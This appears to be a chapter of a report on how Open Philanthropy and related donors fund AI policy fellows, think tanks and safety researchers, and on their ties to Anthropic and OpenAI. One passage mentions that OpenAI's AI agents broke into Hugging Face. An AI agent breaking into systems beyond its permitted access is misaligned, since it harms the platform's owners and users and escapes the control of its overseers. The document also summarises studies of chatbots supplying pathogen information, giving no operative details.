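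The fellows' closest link to a particular policy concerns chip exports. The Washington Examiner found that Horizon, in its own profiles, credited one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls". Another had studied such controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

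### RAND and Biden's order on AI

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became president of RAND. Open Philanthropy soon began giving RAND money for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

| Date | Gift | How Matheny allocated it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |
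| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and a research fund |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same uses as in October 2023 |

These gifts total $27 million, and Open Philanthropy recommended another $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms. Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the April 2023 gift partly because it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work, including at CSET, which it had largely funded. The arrangement fits its preference for funding excellent people without conditions. It gave up control over individual projects, but it already knew Matheny's priorities well. The $6 million went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*, and the center works on the subjects that Open Philanthropy's AI governance team cares about.

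President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the order included all six recommendations that the centre's director had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier.

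RAND described a smaller role. A spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. But at an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny had said RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. Both of RAND's statements could be true if Matheny's staff did the work.

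RAND probably helped write the order, but nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy asked for any of its provisions. The October gift came in the same month as the order, too late to have paid for much of the preparation, though the April gift could have. RAND also routinely gives the government detailed advice. Cruz's evidence doesn't support his letter's description of Open Philanthropy, a separate funder, as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

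Members of Congress had already raised a narrower concern about money going the other way, from the government to outside researchers. Biden's order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out how to test AI models, and the US AI Safety Institute was being set up there. On 14 December 2023 a bipartisan group from the House Science Committee, led by Zoe Lofgren and Frank Lucas, asked how the new institute would award and oversee research money, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023).

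DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to worries about research from groups such as RAND. Both parties supported the letter, and people can want open competition for grants whatever they think of AI risk, so it cannot be dismissed as an attack by opponents of regulation. According to Politico, the House Science Committee also had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow at the time. This evidently did not stop its members from questioning how safety research was funded.

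### Advisers in Britain

In Britain, people worried about catastrophic AI risks mostly entered government as official advisers and employees. Rishi Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called for a slower race to build "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, helped to prepare the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth's fears and Clifford's job do not make either man an effective altruist. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) notes that Politico also traced the influence of organisations linked to effective altruism on British policy.

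Jade Leung, who moved from GovAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, is a clearer link. The institute is part of the government, so she answers to ministers, not to a foundation that could end a fellowship. Donors had their influence earlier, by helping to fund the small field from which the government recruited. In 2023 the government wanted to test advanced models within months and had few other places to find specialists.

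The British connection later caused trouble in Washington. GovAI planned to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British institute in November 2024. According to FedScoop, Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent, citing its comments on American policy and its appearance at a Senate forum on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented GovAI's activities as a European effort to hold back American AI. Cruz was right that GovAI is based abroad, but its largest known donor, Open Philanthropy, is American.

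### Older fellowships and borrowed staff

Outside organisations have long paid people to work in the American government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a congressional fellowship since 1973, and POGO notes that universities, think tanks and industry groups also place fellows there every year. Horizon has supported older programmes too. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $150,000 from Horizon to the science association and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress. Agencies borrow staff on a much larger scale. In its 2025 budget request, the National Science Foundation asked for money to help support 1,630 positions under the 1970 law.

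Another technology billionaire had already used similar arrangements. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office, including its future chief of staff. Winters (2022) pointed out in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Cruz objected to the same office's work on algorithmic discrimination, a concern of AI ethics researchers. So outside money has supported government staff with quite different priorities for AI.

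The government sometimes pays for the people it borrows. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 law while he was at the White House. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, so it had helped fund his previous job but not his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

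Horizon's case is unusual because so many sources of advice shared a donor. Open Philanthropy was supporting fellows in Congress, think tanks that hosted them and groups that tried to influence the same legislation. Matsakis reported in October 2023 that one of its grantees, the Center for AI Safety, had recently registered its first federal lobbyist. A source told her that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was coordinating its work with the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee. A senator's aide who checked a fellow's advice with both organizations might therefore hear the same view from three people with the same funder.

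A fellow's sponsorship matters more when the subject is new. An office with several farming experts can judge what a sponsored fellow says about crop subsidies, but an office whose only AI specialist is a sponsored fellow may have to take that person's word.

Some other fellowships have strict rules about participants' own interests. Health Policy Fellows, which places health professionals in Congress and the executive branch, requires them to leave board positions before interviewing for placements and to stop work on research grants after orientation. Fellows may have personal reasons to favour a former employer, and such rules address this conflict where Horizon's policy on donors cannot.

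### After the change of administration in 2025

Many of the institutions that brought specialists into government outlasted Biden's AI order. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a revised mission. MeriTalk reported that in 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, announced a bill to make its work permanent. Most of Biden's senior AI officials went to universities and think tanks, while some joined AI companies, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* shows that Open Philanthropy continued to support RAND after Trump took office.

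Horizon adapted well to a Republican government. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its hosts have included the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Republicans also need technical staff. Cruz, who opened an inquiry into outside-funded AI staff in July 2024, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

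In the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting for several programmes. Its Career Accelerator helps people who need money and contacts while they move into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). A new AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced people in executive branch offices as soon as possible to work on AI security. Ogar (2026) reported in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that it offers salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows.

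The higher pay may help agencies get expertise quickly, but it makes the fellows harder to keep. In 2023 Zwetsloot had warned against paying so much that the fellowship attracted people who would never accept a government salary. He also said fellowships were not a long-term solution, because the government needed its own permanent experts. An agency that depends on an adviser paid $250,000 may struggle to replace that person when Horizon's money runs out.

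Nolan and Forlini reported that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. In its recruitment notice two months earlier, Horizon had listed the department among the current employers of its former fellows.

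## Whether funded researchers are independent of their funders

A donor can influence what a field concludes without asking for particular results. It can choose researchers who already share its worries. Some of them may keep later doubts to themselves because they need the next grant or hope for a job at an organisation that depends on the same donor. The experts who review their papers may also rely on that donor's money.

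Funders' influence on research is only sometimes dishonest. A donor may choose a researcher for an opinion the researcher sincerely holds. But a researcher who hides a doubt misleads everyone who relies on the work.

### Selection without pressure

Suppose 100 researchers study AI and half of them worry that it will cause a catastrophe. A donor funds 60 per cent of the worried researchers and 20 per cent of the others.

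| | Funded | Not funded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Unworried | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Thirty of the 40 grantees are worried, although nobody has changed their mind. A minister who consults only grantees will hear from three worried experts for every one who is not, even though experts as a whole are evenly divided.

The longer-term effect depends on what the 60 researchers without grants do. If they leave, worried researchers really will outnumber the others in the field by three to one. If they stay but each write only one paper for every three by a grantee, worried researchers will write 110 of every 180 papers, or 61 per cent.

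Even if a donor judges every proposal fairly, the researchers it funds may lean toward thinking AI is dangerous. People who think AI poses little danger are less likely to want to spend two years studying that danger, and those who do apply may have weaker proposals. Agreement among funded researchers is therefore poor evidence that they are right, though the skew doesn't make any particular paper wrong.

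Self-censorship and shared reviewers would make the skew worse. If five of the ten unworried grantees keep quiet, 30 of the 35 who speak, or 86 per cent, are worried. If a journal picks two reviewers at random from the grantees, there is a 56 per cent chance that both are worried, compared with 25 per cent if it picks from all 100 researchers. A weak argument for alarm could then easily be published before any sceptic has read it.

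Nobody outside the funders knows the real percentages. To estimate them, a researcher would need to compare successful and rejected applicants, but public grant databases list only the successful ones.

### Careers within one network

Even researchers without a grant may depend on the same small group of organisations for their next job. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the staff and funders of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called on leading AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that many of the twelve belonged to a network that had grown with effective altruist money.

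One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at CSET, directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

Someone with a career like this knows the field well, but a harsh report from them could offend a former employer, a former colleague and a possible future donor. Bak-Coleman does not accuse Hedley or anyone else of softening a report, and says he is concerned with the structure, not individuals' intentions. His map shows how influence could spread, but finding out whether it has would require comparing these evaluators' reports with reports by outsiders who tested the same models.

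### Researchers who fear losing grants

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp encountered such fears while writing *Democratising Risk* (2021), a paper about the study of existential risk. In it, they criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which draws on longtermism, utilitarianism and transhumanism and tends to treat technological progress as impossible to stop. They thought the approach too flawed and risky for the field to rely on. They also pointed out that much of the field's money came from a few wealthy donors.

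Cremer described the reaction in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and the published version was the 28th. Many effective altruists improved the arguments or disagreed politely, but others accused the two of bad intentions. Some tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures in the movement might make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

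Several people who controlled grants replied that the concerns were not warranted. MacAskill said he was sorry to hear what had happened and offered to help fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker named Nick promised that such criticism wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another commenter wrote that anyone who had warned of upset funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds said the organization was interested in paying for critiques.

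Other readers blamed the paper itself. One called it poorly argued, suggested that this was the main reason for the hostility, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". The same reader argued that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong ideas that would do harm if believed. Others found that alarming because funders would be deciding which ideas were wrong.

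Commenters on Cremer's post discussed how much agreement a donor may reasonably require. An animal rights foundation can obviously prefer applicants who care about animals. But one commenter pointed out that it is hard to measure whether someone shares a basic assumption, so funders keep making qualitative judgements about each researcher. They may end up testing whether the researcher shares their conclusions, such as a particular view of how best to help animals. Similarly, a funder of AI research could begin by asking whether applicants take catastrophic risk seriously and come to doubt the seriousness of anyone who thinks the risk is small.

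Cremer and Kemp's experience is fairly good evidence that people in the field censored themselves and tried to restrain others, and that some acted out of fear of how donors would react before any funder had commented. It is much weaker evidence that donors punish critics, because the scholars who gave the warnings are unnamed, the account comes from one side, and it mentions no lost grant. The funders' assurances are also hard to test, because a researcher they later turn down cannot tell whether the paper affected the decision.

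Two years later, at the end of 2023, Politico reported similar fears in Washington. Its article, which another website republished as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted several researchers who wanted anonymity to protect their funding. One described effective altruists' arrival in the capital as "an epic infiltration". Another complained that policymakers had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Two biosecurity researchers, whose organisations received money from groups linked to the movement, said they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly increase biological risks.

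Readers cannot check whether anyone had threatened these people or whether they were just being careful, as employees often are when they criticise whoever pays them. The quotations are also some evidence in the donors' favour, since they show that sceptics worked at organisations the donors supported. The donors may have accepted their views. But if the sceptics voiced those views only anonymously, the donors may not have known about them, and a minister who read the sceptics' published work would not have known either.

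One critic, the Rutgers University biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell, spoke to Politico on the record. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy has funded extensively. She said her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", even at the expense of other subjects, and did so explicitly to win more grants from Open Philanthropy.

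A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. The spokesperson added that the centre did not direct its work towards existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study them. This doesn't quite answer Connell, who had spoken of catastrophic risks, a much wider category than existential ones. She is also hostile to effective altruism, which she calls a "cult". Her claim is still more useful than the anonymous ones because someone could check it. Internal emails, grant applications or other former employees might show whether managers changed the centre's topics to please a donor.

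Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that his organisation's focus on catastrophic risks did not mean it dismissed all other research. He recalled that people had derided its pandemic work as speculative before Covid. This is a good defence of studying catastrophic risks, but it does not address researchers' fear of speaking openly.

The staff who recommend grants and the donors who fund them may also react differently to criticism. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (Muehlhauser, 2024), Muehlhauser called disagreement from grantees normal and fine. In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure agreed that Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its critics, but he thought this was much less true of Good Ventures and that public criticism of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through. He called this his "honest best guess" and gave no example.

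Habryka developed the point in a podcast introduced by TimothyTelleenLawton (2025) in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. According to Habryka, Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and projects then had to pose an obviously low risk to it, not just a low one. Habryka also argued that staff who must stay on good terms with their main donor will tend to misjudge projects the donor feels strongly about. If he is right, staff could talk themselves out of a project that would be awkward for the donor, who would then not need to veto it.

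### Research and advocacy

Donors also influence what researchers do with their conclusions. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, announced in 2025 that the group would close unless it raised money within 30 days. In his appeal, he argued that people who worry about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He also planned a series of posts to explain why the movement had neglected advocates.

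The group shared its potential donors' worries about biological weapons, AI systems that rapidly improve themselves and a gradual loss of human control. But it openly asked Congress for a strict law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block their release. In less than two years, with an average of about six full-time staff, it held 406 meetings in Congress. Green-Lowe reported that three congressional offices had accepted the group's changes to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

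The group closed. One of its staff later estimated that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, but accepted that the group had made serious mistakes. It had hired too quickly, some employees were in the wrong jobs, and two of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders thought these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group more than once.

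Foundations have ordinary reasons to prefer research to campaigning. A poor research project usually wastes money, while a poor campaign can make an issue partisan or help pass a bad law. The Center for AI Policy's legal status let it campaign for particular laws and candidates, but under American tax rules, donations to such groups are not tax-deductible and many foundations cannot give to them.

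Green-Lowe was right that the largest funder favoured research, as Muehlhauser had openly said in 2024. But a refusal to fund one troubled organisation doesn't show that the preference was wrong or that it caused the refusal. A fairer test would compare how often funders reject advocacy groups and research groups with similar records.

The preference probably makes it easier for a researcher to get a grant to compare several licensing schemes than to campaign for the one that looks best. Each paper may be honest, but policymakers will hear more about the options than about which one researchers recommend.

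### Two studies and a prize

Open Philanthropy's main evidence that it tolerates disagreement is a pair of papers on biological weapons. Berger and Oehlsen say only that it had funded the groups that produced the papers, not that it paid for either paper. The papers also contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

The more worrying result appears to come from *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). In a course at MIT, students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and gave information about how to obtain and produce them. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them.

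Raji, the researcher who audits commercial AI systems, told Politico that people could find the same information through Google. To answer that objection, a study needs a comparison group with only the internet, and RAND's study had one. RAND asked 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Eight teams had a chatbot and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and RAND found that the chatbots did not measurably change the risk.

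"Measurably" is an important qualification because there were so few teams. Only one team used each chatbot in each scenario, so a talented or lazy team could hide a moderate effect. But when RAND announced the results in January 2024, it said without qualification that large language models do not increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state actor, as Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

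Both results could be correct, because a chatbot may give students dangerous information and still add little to what a determined team could find online. The two studies therefore show that Open Philanthropy supported groups with different methods and conclusions, but not that it funded groups who gave opposite answers to the same question.

RAND's result is still useful evidence of independence. After receiving large gifts from Open Philanthropy in 2023, RAND published a finding that weakened one of its funder's main arguments for concern, and Open Philanthropy gave it more money later in 2024. A donor that insisted on alarming results would probably not have continued its funding.

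OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that, in a test with biology experts and students, the company's GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding little danger, whereas RAND had a donor that worried about the danger. Their similar results in the same month make it less likely that either sponsor's interests explain the findings.

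RAND later moved away from its reassuring conclusion. Its paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions for steps in producing a virus. It argues that earlier safety assessments had relied too much on the idea that such work needs practical skills nobody can learn from text. The models had improved, the method was different, and other organisations were becoming more worried too, so the change need not be connected with RAND's growing income from Open Philanthropy. Berger and Oehlsen note that by February 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models were approaching the point at which they could help design biological weapons.

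The funder's other example is an essay prize. Berger and Oehlsen write that the Forecasting Research Institute won the top prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, but the original announcement, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), describes the institute's $75,000 award as separate from the contest. The award was for a report on a tournament in which forecasters assessed threats to humanity. Open Philanthropy called the report the best recent challenge to its worldview on AI.

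Open Philanthropy had also begun funding the institute before awarding the prize. The funding began two months after the tournament ended in October 2022, and Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament itself.

Open Philanthropy's essay contest is evidence of openness, because none of the winning essays simply endorsed the funder's fears about AI. The contest attracted 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six of them. One of the two top prizes of $50,000 went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay disputing an analogy between human evolution and a sudden loss of control over AI. Other winning essays argued that deceptive AI was less than 1 per cent likely by default, and that one way of training AI by imitation was probably safe.

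But the judges were looking for challenges, so unsurprisingly they chose some. Schukraft, who announced the results, told a commenter that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views "a ton". He also said that judges had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Several readers thought the essay about financial markets was weak, though others defended it. A contest like this shows that a funder will pay to hear disagreement, but not that a sceptic could build a career on the funder's grants.

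Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 and raised the yearly average by about 60 per cent, after the institute had seriously challenged the funder's view of AI risk. This is better evidence than the prize or any public promise, although it concerns only one institute, which studies forecasting rather than arguing that AI deserves less attention.

All of this is compatible with the selection example, in which the imaginary donor funds worried researchers at three times the rate of unworried ones. That donor could still truthfully name the ten unworried researchers it funds as proof of its tolerance. Individual cases can disprove the claim that the funder never supports dissent, but they cannot show whether a sceptic and a believer with equally good proposals have the same chance of being funded.

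### Safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has a useful rule for it, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff list every possible conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react. An outside panel could apply the same test more convincingly.

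Readers also can't tell from a disclosure how large any bias is. If a single paper has an interested sponsor, they can compare it with others, but they have much less to compare it with if most specialists share a donor. Funders could help by publishing how many sceptical and how many worried applicants they reject, though applicants who knew about this might adjust their stated views.

A second donor does little to balance the group of funded researchers unless its preferences differ from the first donor's. Suppose a second donor joins the selection example and chooses independently. If it also funds 60 per cent of the worried researchers and 20 per cent of the unworried, the two donors together will fund 42 worried researchers and 18 unworried ones, and the worried share will fall only from 75 to 70 per cent. If it instead funds 20 per cent of the worried and 60 per cent of the unworried,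 the two donors will fund 34 from each group.

This is a problem for a field whose new donors mostly share the old ones' concerns. Their money may also come from similar sources. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI investments, as the OpenAI Foundation and donors who work at AI companies clearly are. A fall in AI share prices could then hurt several apparently separate funders at once.

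Researchers would often be less independent if a company funded them instead. Redwood Research investigated OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That makes Redwood dependent on a donor, but it would have had a more direct reason to go easy on OpenAI if it had needed OpenAI's money.

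Cremer wanted more radical changes, including breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers, paying for critical work and giving the community some control over how funders distribute money. Community control would reduce any one donor's power. It might also make funding more conventional, because a large group is less likely than one enthusiastic officer to back a strange idea. Paying for criticism is easier to arrange, and MacAskill offered to do it, but the funder would still choose its critics unless it handed that choice to someone else.

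Preregistration is one safeguard that applies to the research itself. Researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, so they cannot quietly drop a test that gives an unwelcome result. This would be useful for experiments on biological risk, but it would do little for a paper on whether the United States should sign an AI treaty, which depends more on argument than on data. Preregistration also cannot correct a donor's choice of question.

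In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each side. Researchers from the MIT and RAND groups could, for example, agree on the tasks, the number of teams and a comparison group with access only to the internet. Neither side could then easily dismiss the result by calling the method biased. But such projects are slow, and the sceptics also need funding. A donor that funds both sides still decides which disagreement is worth studying.

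Navaie proposed a broader research code in July 2026, with eight principles for AI safety and alignment research and a three-level scale on which journals, funders and laboratories could score a project. Researchers would have to document their claims well enough for outsiders to challenge them, and one principle requires independent verification. The code has four levels of disclosure, which would let researchers withhold some dangerous or commercially confidential details. It does not certify that any AI system is safe.

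The evidence for the code is preliminary. When Navaie used the scale to assess eight published papers, agreement between raters was 0.79, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Different people can therefore apply the scale similarly, but nobody yet knows whether research that follows the code is more reliable. In his separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his standard for transparency. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, was still under way.

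The code suits technical claims better than policy research, because an outside team can repeat a test of an AI model but cannot rerun a country's decision to restrict chip exports. Policy researchers could still publish their assumptions, say what evidence would change their minds, and ask someone outside their funding network to review a draft.

Adoption is also a problem, because a team that follows strict rules alone has extra work while its competitors publish faster. A large funder could solve this by making the code a condition of its grants and paying for the checks. That would give the funder even more control over how the field works, so ideally someone else would pay the people who do the checking.

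## Financial and personal ties to AI companies

Some of the people who pay for AI governance research have also owned shares in AI companies, sat on their boards or married their executives. Most of these ties are to OpenAI, which received a large grant from Open Philanthropy when OpenAI was a non-profit, or to Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with money from some of effective altruism's main donors.

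### The OpenAI grant and the Amodei family

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money, since OpenAI already had wealthy backers.

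The funder disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could see the conflict of interest but could not tell how much friendship had influenced the grant, which was the funder's largest AI grant at the time.

The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several former employees as saying the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021.

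Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. He led the latest revision of its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* He had previously made AI a priority for the field's largest funder, whose grantees assess Anthropic.

Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board affected governance grants more directly. He held it for about three years, until May 2024, while running Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme. He therefore recommended money for policy institutes while owing a director's duties to a company those institutes might want regulated.

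Anthropic also gave people close to the movement a formal role in governing the company. In 2023 it announced a trust that would eventually choose most of its directors. The first five trustees included Christiano; Matheny, who was running RAND; and Robinson, who soon became head of CEA. Matheny stepped down that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

### What happened to donors' shares in Anthropic

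Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. FTX invested $500 million the following year. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The profit went towards repaying customers and other creditors, so the charities that had lost their Future Fund grants gained nothing.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman refused to name the non-profit, according to a New York Times report quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. On the day of the listing, he told the newspaper that the couple had invested "to promote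 safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

The transfer ended the couple's personal interest in the share price, but they may still have a charitable interest, because a higher price would mean more money for whatever the non-profit supports. Without knowing the non-profit's name, outsiders cannot check whether it funds AI policy research or who decides when to sell the shares.

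It is less clear how much of his Anthropic stake Tallinn still holds, and therefore how much the Survival and Flourishing Fund's future grants depend on the company's share price.

### Coefficient Giving's own investments

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies because some work on AI safety and biosecurity happens in businesses that cannot easily take a grant. In October 2026 it adopted a standard practice of giving the shares it receives directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The practice is meant to keep its AI policy work credibly independent, since neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will normally have a financial interest in the companies it funds.

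This is a better safeguard than disclosure because it removes most of the financial interest instead of just describing it. But "standard practice" allows for exceptions, and the promise covers Coefficient Giving's future equity, so it doesn't settle what happens to the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away in 2025.

Donating the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation also leaves Coefficient Giving a small indirect benefit, because it has supported the charity for 15 years. If the charity sold $50 million of donated shares, Coefficient Giving could cut its own grants by that amount and spend the money elsewhere. That is a much weaker temptation than owning the shares, and donating them to a charity Coefficient Giving had never funded would remove it.

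### Staff who moved between institutes and companies

Many of the people who built the governance field have worked for the companies it studies, and several have moved more than once.

| Person | Governance or funding work | Company role |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded GovAI | Moved to Google DeepMind in 2021 |
| Jade Leung | GovAI, later the UK AI Security Institute | Worked at OpenAI in between |
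| Cullen O'Keefe | GovAI, later the Institute for Law & AI | Worked at OpenAI in between |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy, then CSET | On OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, while at CSET |
| Beth Barnes | Founded METR | Worked at OpenAI before that |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2025 | Moved to Anthropic in November 2025 |

Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI, which someone there summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He spoke only for himself, but showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. Many employees would do the same, but it suggests that even a personal account of such a move is sensitive.

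Effective altruism conferences help to maintain the movement's ties to AI companies. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for one in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, according to Transformer. Three of Anthropic's founders also have public ties to the movement. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and Ben Mann wrote a blog post in 2019 explaining why he had come to identify as an effective altruist.

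Staff moves between AI companies and governance research institutes give the companies people who have thought about regulation and the institutes people who know how an AI lab works. But anyone hoping to make such a move has a reason to soften their criticism of potential employers.

Former employees of AI companies are often much blunter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight, one of the evaluators in the network that Bak-Coleman mapped. He told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

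### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and then for CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a trustee of the charity that housed CEA. Both women advised GovAI. The other two, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to effective altruism.

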